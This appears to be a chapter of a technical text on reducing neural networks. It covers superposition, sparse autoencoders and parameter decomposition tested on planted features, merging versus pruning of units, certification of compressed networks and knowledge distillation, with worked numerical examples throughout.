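The two halves of the Gaussian-process network are a more serious case. They share no units and work differently, yet each can do the task. If we only want to preserve the classification, both are acceptable reductions and nothing in that requirement favours either. If the reduced model must also predict what happens when someone switches off a localised unit, the oscillatory half is useless, because it has nothing that corresponds to that unit. A stricter requirement therefore rules out both halves and calls for a larger model. (Explanations based on interventions have a uniqueness problem of their own, which belongs with the experiments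 on interventions.)

Which units are best to keep also depends on how many are kept. Aldrigo and colleagues found three regimes in Hopfield networks, depending on the number of neurons retained, and a qualitatively different group of neurons was the most informative in each. It may therefore be a mistake to rank units by importance once and then delete the lowest-ranked ones.

### Three features in two units

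So far, the parts of the reduced model have been units. Superposition makes this a poor choice, because single units then take part in several features. Suppose a layer has to represent three features, A, B and C, each with a strength between 0 and 1, but has only two units:

h₁ = −0.71A − 0.26B + 0.97C

h₂ = 0.71A − 0.97B + 0.26C

If we plot h₁ against h₂, the three features point in directions 120° apart. A later layer can read each of them with one weighted sum and a ReLU:

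A = ReLU(−0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂)

B = ReLU(−0.26h₁ − 0.97h₂)

C = ReLU(0.97h₁ + 0.26h₂)

If only A is present, with strength 1, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the readout is exact. But if A and B are both present at full strength, each comes out as 0.5. With all three at full strength, h₁ and h₂ are both zero, so all three outputs are zero. Superposition works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at a time.

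The two units can't be reduced to one. Their average loses A completely, because A raises one unit as much as it lowers the other. Keeping only h₁ doesn't work either, since a value of −0.26 could come from B at full strength or A at 0.37. No single number can represent all three features, because either one feature leaves it at zero or at least two give it the same sign. In the first case that feature is lost, and in the second a weak case of one feature looks like a strong case of the other.

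But if the network's output depends only on A, the number −0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂ is enough as long as the features appear one at a time. Neither unit could replace it, nor could their average. Grouping units by similarity would miss this reduction, but a search for the right direction could find it.

The layer has three features but only two units, so a full list of its features is longer than a list of its units. Describing it by features is shorter only for a particular input, where "C at 0.7" replaces two activations. For a large network, the complete list of features may be much longer than the list of units.

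### Recovering planted directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a list of directions, called a dictionary, from a layer's activations. It turns the activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs them as a sum of the directions weighted by these numbers. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few nonzero numbers. To test the method, researchers choose the directions, generate artificial activations from them and check which directions the autoencoder finds.

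In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features. When all features were equally common, TopK, which allows exactly 20 nonzero numbers per input, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), although each accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations. TopK's success on the same data shows that the others did not fail because the features were impossible to find.

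In real networks, some features are much more common than others. When feature frequencies varied this way, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, mainly the most common ones. All four explained 71% of the variation, so this figure doesn't distinguish the better dictionary from the worse ones.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used more realistic artificial data. The data contained 16,384 planted features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. Some features tended to occur together, and others formed hierarchies, so that a feature like "dog" could be present only if "animal" was. The autoencoders could learn only 4,096 features, because dictionaries for language models are probably also too small. The benchmark scored each learned feature from 0 to 1 on how well it detected the closest planted one, penalising both misses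 and false alarms. The best autoencoder scored about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was present in the activations. Matching Pursuit autoencoders gave the best reconstructions but learned poor features, and their reconstructions improved as the planted directions overlapped more. They apparently used the overlaps to fit the data without learning the directions themselves.

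Much smaller dictionaries can fail too. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran 200 fits on data in which some features occurred only together with others. Earlier theory for two such features predicted that the ideal solution would merge them. No fit merged features or recovered the full dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical learned direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest planted direction. Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and the criterion for success was 0.95. The fits also used about ten times as many nonzero numbers as the true description.

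Sparsity probably partly explains why some tests succeed and others fail. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that these methods generally recover all features only if the features are extremely sparse, and confirms this on artificial data. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports a new training algorithm that recovered nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions. Each sample contained only three features, compared with about 20 in 100 dimensions in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns against treating such percentages as the same measure of recovery, because the studies generate their data and match the directions in different ways.

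These experiments also test only one part of a reduction, namely whether a method finds the right coarse quantities in a list of activations. They can't test whether it recovers the right rule, because no network computes anything with the planted features.

### Recovering planted mechanisms

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights to find the rule. The method assumes that the weights are the sum of separate mechanisms, each of which matters for only some inputs. The paper leaves open whether real networks satisfy this assumption.

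Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into pieces that each have one input direction and one output direction. A second small model predicts how important each piece is for each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A penalty keeps the predictions low, so training favours splits in which each input needs only a few pieces.

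The first test was a network that passes five sparse features through two units, much like the example with three. It should have five mechanisms, one per feature. The method could use up to 20 pieces but used only five, which matched the planted directions with a cosine similarity of 1.000. It did equally well with 40 features in ten dimensions. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a matrix that copies the two hidden values, the method correctly found two more pieces, whereas the older method from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* failed.

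Even these two extra pieces are not unique. A matrix that copies two values can be split along any two perpendicular directions, so only the sum of the pieces is meaningful.

A harder test used a network with 50 hidden units that was supposed to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The new method split the hidden layer's incoming weights into 100 mechanisms, one per input, and treated all its outgoing weights as a single mechanism. The older method had split the outgoing weights into about 100 mechanisms as well. Bushnaq and colleagues had not been sure which answer was right, and they concluded that the older method was wrong because one of its settings had a poor value. The answer treated as known for this network therefore depended partly on the method being tested.

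The network probably didn't do what its designers assumed. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) later found that the network's design accidentally mixed a little of every input into the other outputs. The network did better than expected mainly by correcting for this mixing. When they removed the mixing, the network did no better on sparse inputs than one that computes 50 of the functions exactly and ignores the other 50.

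In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repaired the test by removing the connection that caused the mixing and training the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. This penalizes large errors more heavily, so the network no longer does better by ignoring half of the functions. The new network handles all 100 inputs about equally well. Each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven units, and each unit belongs to 10 to 12 such sets.

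Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could describe most of this network with a table of which units belong to each input's set, plus three numbers: one weight for units in the set, one for units outside it, and a scale for the output. A network rebuilt from this description had 1.13 times the original's loss, compared with about 28 times for a network that ignores half of the inputs. The description is shorter than the original, which has 10,000 weights, but its table still has 5,000 yes-or-no entries.

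They then replaced the table with one of their own design, in which every input has five units and the sets overlap as little as possible. The loss was 1.12 times the original's, so the exact assignment of units to inputs hardly affects performance. A short recipe for constructing a table can therefore replace the table itself if the goal is a network of about the same quality. Predicting the original network's particular errors, or the effect of switching off its 17th unit, still requires the original table.

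### From planted cases to large networks

A failure on planted data is strong evidence against a method, because the designers usually give it favourable conditions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make this argument for their benchmark, in which every feature is a straight direction, as sparse autoencoders assume. Success is weaker evidence. They warn that real features may not all be straight directions, that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, and that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to plant. But their benchmark reproduces several patterns already seen in language models, including which types of autoencoder reconstruct well but detect concepts poorly, so at least some of the results carry over to real networks.

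Knowing the correct reduction also makes the method easier to tune. In the tests by Bushnaq and colleagues, a penalty that was too weak gave several pieces for the same feature, and one that was too strong split a single mechanism into many. Someone who knows there should be 100 pieces can see which setting is right. For a large network, researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as how well the pieces reproduce the output.

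Such signs can mislead. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders, on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with versions in which they fixed either the feature directions or the contexts that activate them at random or nearly at random. The best of these versions scored about as well as the ordinary autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily the features could be interpreted and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

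Redundancy also makes the parts of a network harder to recover. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, trained a small network to copy a number in two separate layers, though either layer alone was enough to do the copying. Their form of parameter decomposition missed many of the planted parts. A method that selects the fewest parts sufficient for the output need not keep both copies, just as it need not keep both halves of the Gaussian-process network. Large networks may well contain many such duplicates.

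Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) have since applied parameter decomposition to a language model with 67 million weights in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Instead of shrinking pieces at random, they chose the shrinking to do as much damage as possible, which tests more strictly whether a piece is unnecessary. They report that most pieces have an interpretable role, but also remark that it is an assumption that a network of this kind has "true" mechanisms at all. Two decompositions of this model from different random starts agreed only partly, with average cosine similarities of 0.48 for the pieces' output directions and 0.51 for their input directions. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, as with the two pieces of the copying matrix.

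The number of parts also depends on which inputs the description has to cover. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the same model for two short prompts of Python code, they found 77 parts, while the same prompts activate at least 1,708 parts in the full decomposition. Parts that always work together on two prompts can merge into one, but they have to stay separate if other inputs use them separately.

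An intermediate test is to look for mechanisms in a real language model that people have already worked out by hand. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tested its decomposition on a well-studied circuit that completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Without being trained on labels for the circuit, the decomposition found weights for several of the known steps, including detecting that a name has occurred twice and copying the other name. But the known steps come from earlier researchers' explanation of the circuit, which could have the same omissions as the decomposition.

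## Trials of removing and merging units in trained networks

Exact duplicates of units are rare in trained networks, but near-duplicates are common. In *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress*, Wang, Šikić and colleagues (2025) paired similar units in each layer of ResNet18, an image-recognition network, and found many with correlated activations. We can merge the similar units or prune the layer, which means deleting the units that seem least important. Neither method preserves the network's behaviour exactly, so researchers have to measure the error on each network.

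### Two nearly parallel units

Suppose that two ReLU units feed one output:

y = 2·ReLU(1.0x₁ + 0.5x₂) + 1·ReLU(0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂)

The incoming weights (1.0, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.6) point in directions about 7° apart. Neither list is a multiple of the other, so proportional lumping would keep both units. The simplest approximate merge averages the incoming weights and adds the outgoing ones:

y ≈ 3·ReLU(0.95x₁ + 0.55x₂)

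We can also take a weighted average, in which each unit counts in proportion to its outgoing weight. The first unit then counts twice as much as the second:

y ≈ 3·ReLU(0.967x₁ + 0.533x₂)

| Input | Original | Plain average | Weighted average | Second unit deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.90 | 2.85 | 2.90 | 2.00 |
| (0, 1) | 1.60 | 1.65 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| (1, −1) | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
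| (1, −1.6) | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

The weighted average is exact whenever both units are on, because ReLU then leaves their inputs unchanged and the network is linear. It fails for the last input, where only the first unit is on. Deleting the second unit is exact there, since that unit was off. The error from a merge therefore depends on how often only one of the two units is on, which depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

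### Model folding

Wang and colleagues extended merging to whole layers in a method they call model folding. The method represents each unit as a single list of its incoming and outgoing weights, then uses the k-means algorithm to sort these lists into k groups, where k is the number of units to keep. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns each list to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each group then becomes one unit, with the average of the group's incoming weights and the sum of its outgoing weights.

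Wang and colleagues call k-means optimal because it aims to minimise the total squared distance between the original lists and the averages that replace them. But the algorithm can settle on a grouping that doesn't reach that minimum. It also measures distance between weights, and the altered tanh example showed that the nearest weights don't always give the nearest behaviour.

Including outgoing weights in the lists that k-means compares can prevent an exact merge. If two units are identical except for outgoing weights of 5 and −1, their lists are at least 6 apart, so k-means may put them into different groups.

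Merging also reduces the variance of the activations. Many image networks use batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each unit's total input to have a mean of zero and a variance of one over the training data. An average of several such inputs varies less than each input alone. The earlier formula for averages of correlated units gives a variance of 0.625 for the average of four inputs with a correlation of 0.5. Later layers then receive weaker signals than they did in training, an effect known as variance collapse. Multiplying the merged unit's input by 1/√0.625, or about 1.26, restores the variance.

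The existing method REPAIR computes the correction by running training data through the network. Wang and colleagues developed two alternatives for when the training data is unavailable. One estimates the correlations from the weights, assuming that the layer's inputs are independent. The other generates a batch of artificial images from the original network and measures the statistics on them.

They tested these corrections on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10, without retraining. At 50% compression in every layer, simply averaging the statistics caused variance collapse, while IFM, an earlier data-free method, made the variance too large. Both new corrections kept the variance close to its original value and performed nearly as well as the correction based on real data. At each level of compression, accuracy was highest when the last layer's variance stayed near its original value.

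Wang and colleagues also folded LLaMA-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. They report results comparable to those of methods that use data and retraining.

However, correcting the variance doesn't restore the differences between merged units. If two units responded differently to an image, the folded network has only one response for both, and rescaling makes that response larger or smaller for every image.

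### Fitting the merged unit to activations

Averaging weights works less well when the activation function is curved. Suppose two sigmoid units receive total inputs of about 4.6 and 0. Their activations are 0.99 and 0.50, which average 0.745. A unit with their averaged weights receives a total input of about 2.3, so its activation is 0.91. This is the same kind of error as in the mean-field example with inputs of 0 and 4.

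Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026), in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, avoid this by choosing the activation first. For each group of units, their method goes through these steps:

1. Run a sample of inputs through the network and record the activations.
2. For each input, take a weighted average of the group's activations, in which units with larger outgoing weights count for more. This is the target for the merged unit.
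3. Apply the inverse of the sigmoid, ln(a/(1 − a)), to get the total input that would produce the target. For a target of 0.745 this is about 1.07.
4. Use least squares to find the incoming weights and bias that come closest to these total inputs over the whole sample.
5. Add up the group's outgoing weights.

The method then runs the same inputs through the merged layer before moving to the next, so that later layers are fitted to the activations they will receive. Step 4 minimises the error in the total input, which is easier to calculate than the error in the activation but not equivalent to it. An error of 0.5 in the total input barely changes an activation close to 1, but changes one near 0.5 considerably.

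Kuniya and Ohkubo tested both removing and merging units in networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each hidden layer had 1,024 sigmoid units, though the paper describes three hidden layers in its text and two in its list of settings. They trained ten networks from different random starts, then reduced every hidden layer by the same number of units without retraining. When they pruned the units with the smallest weights, accuracy stayed high at first and then fell steeply. When they merged units, accuracy stayed high under much stronger compression.

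They also separated the choice of groups from the construction of the merged unit, and used either weights or activations for each:

| Step | From weights | From activations |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the groups | k-means on each unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights | k-means on each unit's activations for 10,000 training images |
| Building the merged unit | weighted average of the weights | the five steps above |

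The best combination used weights to choose the groups and activations to build the merged units. Kuniya and Ohkubo suggest that activations contain only partial information about a unit because they depend on the chosen inputs. Weights may also have worked better for choosing groups because the lists of activations leave out the outgoing weights, which had proved useful in preliminary tests.

Results were similar when random noise replaced the training images. The noise was good enough for building the merged units but made the groups much worse. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of small clothing images, the differences were smaller, and averaging weights did well at moderate compression. All of these networks were small and fully connected. The method also needs an activation function with an inverse, which rules out ReLU because it maps every negative input to zero.

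### Merging ReLU units that respond alike

Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, compare activations but leave the surviving unit's incoming weights unchanged. They wanted smaller networks for use inside optimisation software, which needs an on/off variable for every ReLU unit. The software's running time typically grows exponentially with the number of these variables.

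The method can merge two units if their activations, minus each unit's average, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 over a large sample of inputs, and their on/off patterns match on all but a small share of that sample. It then keeps one unit and approximates the other as a multiple of the kept unit plus a constant.

On the three inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the two parallel units above have activations (1, 0.5, 1.5) and (0.9, 0.6, 1.5). The best multiple is 0.986 and the constant is 0.014, so merging the units would raise the first unit's outgoing weight from 2 to 2.986 and the output bias by 0.014. The output errors would be about 0.10, −0.09 and −0.01, which cancel on average. But the cosine similarity is only 0.98, so the method would keep both units.

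Plate and colleagues also remove units that are on for at most 10% of the sample, if a limited shift of the bias can switch them off permanently. In a further step, they shift the biases of units that are almost always on so that those units never switch off. These units stay in the network but no longer need an on/off variable.

The table uses R² to compare the result with pruning. R² is the share of the variation in the correct answers that a network's predictions account for. Each network computes either a standard test function with several peaks or the outcome of a chemical process.

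| Task and hidden layers | Original | Merged, no retraining | Pruned by 20%, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks function, 5 layers of 25 units | 0.9997 | 0.9875 | 0.8642 |
| Making carbon monoxide, 6 layers of 30 | 1.0000 | 0.9854 | 0.9940 |
| Biomass gasification, 4 layers of 30 | 0.9998 | 0.9994 | 0.9963 |

The number of units the merging method removed varied between networks, so the comparison isn't at equal size. It still shows that merging can preserve accuracy without retraining, though merging didn't perform best in every case.

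Reduction could make the software much faster. It failed to solve any of the five original eight-layer gasification networks within two hours, but solved all five reduced versions in about two and a half minutes on average, including the time for the reduction. The original networks had at most 240 hidden units, so a modest reduction can make a solver much faster and still leave too much for a person to read.

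### Merging compared with pruning

*Cut Less, Fold More* (Saukh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason to expect less damage from merging units than from deleting them. Any pruned layer has a merged counterpart that keeps the surviving units as they are and combines all the deleted ones into a single extra unit. Deleting units amounts to replacing their incoming weights with zeros, whereas merging replaces them with their average, which is always at least as close to the original weights as zeros are.

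If the two deleted units have incoming weights (1.0, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.6), replacing both with zeros gives a total squared distance of 2.42 from the original weights, while replacing both with their average gives 0.01. But if the weights are (1.0, 0.5) and (−1.0, −0.5), their average is zero, so merging has no advantage over deletion.

The theorem compares a merged layer with a pruned layer that has one unit fewer. It also concerns only the change in the weights. A smaller change in the weights lowers the upper limit on the change in the network's loss, but the loss can still rise more after merging than after pruning.

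Saukh and colleagues therefore compared the two methods at equal size on more than 1,000 image-recognition networks that differed in architecture and training. Merging usually gave higher accuracy, and its advantage was largest at moderate to high compression. The advantage could disappear or reverse, for example in networks trained with very high learning rates. After both versions were retrained for one to five passes through the data, the merged networks were generally still more accurate.

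### Fewer units in language models

The same study includes 18 language models with 60 million weights each, all of the LLaMA type but trained with different settings. Saukh and colleagues removed 20% or 50% of the units in the feed-forward layers, the part of a language model that processes each token separately. They left attention alone and did no retraining. Here are the perplexities of four of these models:

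| Original | 20% removed, merging | 20% removed, pruning | 50% removed, merging | 50% removed, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29.25 | 44.28 | 51.46 | 288.83 | 323.68 |
| 29.75 | 46.55 | 56.18 | 165.21 | 353.35 |
| 29.85 | 67.69 | 102.41 | 367.94 | 977.92 |
| 32.20 | 47.54 | 46.57 | 216.36 | 174.58 |

A perplexity of 30 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 30 equally likely tokens. The first model had the lowest perplexity before compression, and removing a fifth of its units by merging raised its perplexity by about half. The second had the lowest perplexity after losing half its units, but this was still more than five times its original value. Merging did better than pruning in 16 of the 18 models when 20% of units were removed, and in 15 when 50% were removed. The exceptions were all models trained with the lowest learning rate, like the last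 one in the table.

The second and third models perform almost equally well before compression, but pruning 20% of the units leaves one with a score of 56 and the other with 102. A network's performance is therefore a poor guide to how many of its units are redundant. How it was trained also matters, so a reduction that works for one network may fail for another with the same architecture and nearly the same score.

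Retraining would probably recover much of the loss but, as with the retrained state-space models, might not restore the original model's behaviour. These models are also tiny by current standards, and the result for LLaMA-7B suggests that larger ones may have more units they could do without.

### How many units remain

Even successful reductions leave far more units than a person could follow. Saukh and colleagues give the example of a vision network of width 768, which is still 384 wide after being halved. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 feed-forward units, about 352,000 in total. If half could be removed without loss, about 176,000 would remain, each with thousands of weights.

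Published compression figures often count weights rather than units, which can make the reduction in units look larger than it is. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Neuron Merging*, removed 64% of the weights of VGG-16, another image-recognition network, and kept an accuracy of 93.16% on CIFAR-10 without retraining. Removing units from two neighbouring layers shrinks both dimensions of the weight matrix between them. If every layer had shrunk in the same proportion, the network would have kept 60% of its units when it kept 36% of its weights.

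None of these methods determines how many units a network needs. In model folding, the user chooses the number of units, k. In the method of Plate and colleagues, thresholds for similarity and activity set the number. *Big2Small* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole field of model compression as fragmented, with each method developed from its own rules of thumb.

Each group of merged units also need not have a separate function. K-means always returns k groups, even for random weights. It groups similar units, but a part of a network that carries out some task might consist of very different units that depend on one another. Merging by similarity is not designed to group such units together.

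A better test of function would look for groups of units with strong connections among themselves, compare them with groups found in shuffled weights, and check whether switching off a group disables one particular ability. A good score after merging requires only that the units in each group were nearly interchangeable on the inputs tested.

### What an average hides

Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, 50 of which require a rare skill. The original network answers 45 of those 50 correctly, and the reduced network answers none. Overall accuracy drops by less than half a percentage point, and a small gain on the other questions could hide the drop.

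Pruning can easily cause losses of this kind, because most rules for choosing units use some sort of average. For example, a unit might be on for 5% of inputs, with an activation of 2 each time and an outgoing weight of 1. The rule of Plate and colleagues allows its removal if the necessary shift in bias is small enough. Removing it lowers the next unit's total input by 2 for those 5%. The method then adds 0.1 to the next unit's bias to correct the average, which leaves an error of 0.1 for 95% of inputs and −1.9 for the other 5%. The average error is zero, but the inputs that depended on the unit lose almost all of its contribution.

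In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues found that compression changed the predictions of image-recognition networks on a small set of unusual examples. This may be partly because a unit that responds only to unusual inputs looks unimportant on average, and so may be removed. The changes in prediction observed after quantization are not evidence for or against this explanation, because quantization doesn't remove units.

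Averages over several networks can also mislead. Each R² in the table above is a mean over five networks, and Plate and colleagues traced the lower value for the peaks function to individual networks for which the thresholds were too permissive. If four of the five had stayed at 0.9997, the reported mean of 0.9875 would put the fifth at about 0.94.

Local errors matter especially in optimisation, because the software searches for the input with the most extreme output and so tends to find places where a network is wrong. On the peaks function, the minimum found with either the original or the merged networks was within about 0.3% of the true minimum. With the pruned networks, the error was about 21%.

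### Certifying most inputs

Xiang and Shao's method, described earlier, bounds the worst-case error, but a single bad input is enough to make that bound useless. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) instead guarantees that the outputs of the original and compressed networks differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the allowed inputs. It can therefore distinguish a compressed network that differs from the original by more than ε on 0.5% of inputs from one that does so on 10%, whereas a worst-case test rejects both.

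The calculation runs through both networks together and bounds the difference between them at each layer. This gives a tighter bound than limiting each output separately. If we know only that both outputs lie between 0 and 10, we can't rule out a difference of 10, even if they are always within 0.01 of each other. Pruned units stay in the calculation with an activation of zero so that the layers still line up.

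At the end, the difference lies between two linear functions of the input. Li and colleagues convert these functions into a value for γ using Bernstein's inequality, a result from probability theory that accounts for how much the difference varies. PROVEN, an earlier method for single networks, used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range.

One example has a single input x, equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The difference between the networks lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the networks agree on at least 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's inequality raises this guarantee to 23.6%.

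With a single input variable, we can also calculate the answer directly. The upper function never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one falls below −0.5 only if x is less than about −0.56, so the networks must agree on at least 77.8% of input values. A low certified share may therefore be due to the inequality rather than the networks, but the direct calculation becomes much harder with thousands of input variables.

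Li and colleagues tested SimCert on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden units each, and on larger networks for recognising images. The largest had five layers of 2,048 units, trained on CIFAR-10, from which they pruned between 1% and 15%. The certificates for this network cover changes to 30 randomly chosen pixels of an image, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1:

| Pruned | Tolerance ε | Largest certified change, worst case | Largest certified change, 99.99% of inputs |
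|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.439 |

Excluding 0.01% of the inputs extends the certified range by 9% to 20%. The range is larger at 15% than at 10% because the tolerance is looser, so the larger range doesn't mean that the more heavily pruned network is more faithful.

The 99.99% is a share of all possible changes of the permitted size, each counted as equally likely, not of the images a network would meet in use. The certificate doesn't limit how far apart the outputs may be for the remaining 0.01%. At 15% pruning, about 8,700 of the 10,240 hidden units remain. SimCert currently handles only feedforward networks, and Li and colleagues leave transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to future work.

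## Trials of training a smaller network to imitate a larger one

Distillation trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the original network, the teacher. Unlike pruning and merging, it does not start from the original network's units. The student can have any architecture and is usually smaller than the teacher. If it imitated the teacher perfectly, its number of units would be an upper limit on how many the teacher's behaviour requires.

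Rich Caruana and colleagues trained a single model to imitate an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean later gave the method its usual form and its name, distillation, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

### Learning from the wrong answers

A network that sorts inputs into categories computes a score z for each possible answer. It then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

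pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a teacher gives these scores to a photograph of a dog:

| Answer | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| cat | 2 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| car | 0 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

An ordinary training label for a picture of a dog is just "dog". The teacher's probabilities also show that this dog looks more like a cat than a car, and the higher temperature gives that information more weight.

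The effect is stronger when the teacher is very confident. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, the teacher gives a handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7. Both probabilities are too small to influence training. At a temperature of 20, the 3 becomes about half as probable as the 2, and the 7 about a third as probable as the 2.

The student's loss, which training tries to reduce, has two parts:

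loss = (1 − α)·T²·H(p, q) + α·H(y, q₁)

Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, q₁ is the student's probabilities at temperature 1, and y is the correct label. H(p, q) is the cross-entropy −Σ pᵢ·log qᵢ, which is smallest when q equals p. The weight α sets how much the correct labels count, and if it is 0, the student only imitates the teacher. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a low α. The factor T² compensates for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

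Suppose the student's scores for the dog photograph are 4, 0 and 2, so that it ranks the car above the cat. The loss on the correct label is the same for these scores as for the teacher's, because both give "dog" a probability of 0.87. The imitation term pushes the score for "cat" up and the score for "car" down. With the factor T² included, the strength of this push is 0.10 at T = 1 and 0.48 at T = 4.

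At very high temperatures, distillation amounts to matching the larger network's scores, apart from a constant added to all of them. Matching all the scores isn't always best. In tests on handwritten digits, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers. Students with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4, probably because such a small network can't match every score and does better to ignore the lowest ones.

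### A student that never saw a 3

The teacher in those tests had two hidden layers of 1,200 units and made 67 errors on the test images. A network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors after ordinary training but 74 after distillation at a temperature of 20. The teacher had been trained on slightly shifted images, and the student apparently gained some of the benefit without seeing any of them.

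Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong, mostly because its output bias for "3" was much too low. They raised that bias by 3.5, the amount that gave the best result on the test images, and the student then got only 14 wrong. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had evidently contained enough information about what a 3 looks like for the student to recognise most 3s once its bias was corrected.

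These are counts of errors, so they measure accuracy and not fidelity.

### How often students agree with their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, directly measured the disagreement between student and teacher. In most of their experiments, the student had the same architecture as each teacher network, so it could in principle copy a single teacher perfectly. They also set α to 0, so the student was trained only to imitate.

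In a test with a small network for handwritten digits, the student gave the same answer as its teacher on over 99% of test images when it had enough training images. Agreement was much lower for ResNet-56, a deeper image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Student and teacher agreed on less than 80% of test images, even after Stanton and colleagues had added many artificial images to the student's training data. The student had been more accurate than the teacher, so its accuracy fell as agreement rose.

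Agreement was somewhat higher when the teacher was an ensemble of five such networks. The best of many ways of varying the training images gave 86% agreement, and simple crops and flips at a temperature of 4 gave 84.5%.

Some of this agreement doesn't come from imitation, since any two accurate networks agree on easy images. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students to imitate an independent teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

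They traced the problem partly to training. In a simpler test with the smaller ResNet-20, the student matched its teacher on only 79% of the images used to train it. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised this to 83%. They then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With up to 25% of the teacher's weights in the mixture, training still produced a poor imitation. With 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%, which showed that a faithful student existed but ordinary training hadn't found it.

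Later studies confirm that distillation brings students closer to their teachers without making them exact copies. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), a ResNet18 student learned from a larger ResNet50 on ImageNet. At best, it disagreed with the teacher on 23.5% of images, compared with 26.4% for a control student. The distance between the student's and teacher's probabilities fell much more, from 0.260 to 0.106. Distillation can thus change a student's probabilities considerably while rarely changing its top answer. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that fidelity always fell short of 100%, but that across training sets of several sizes, students with higher fidelity gained more accuracy from distillation.

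In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), the networks classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by high-energy collisions. Distillation reduced the divergence between teacher and student in all 30 pairs, by more than half on average. On some jets, a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, and distillation moved the student's outputs towards the teacher's mistakes. Overall, distillation removed many more mistakes than it added.

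Imitating a teacher can make a student less accurate, because the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the right answer is 10, the teacher's answer is 8 and the student's is 11, perfect imitation doubles the student's error from 1 to 2. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses similar cases, in which the imitation error falls but the error on the real task stalls.

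A network's top answers are also only part of its behaviour. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that retaining the larger network's score should not be the default evidence of success, and cites research on separate losses in robustness, privacy and the refusal of harmful requests.

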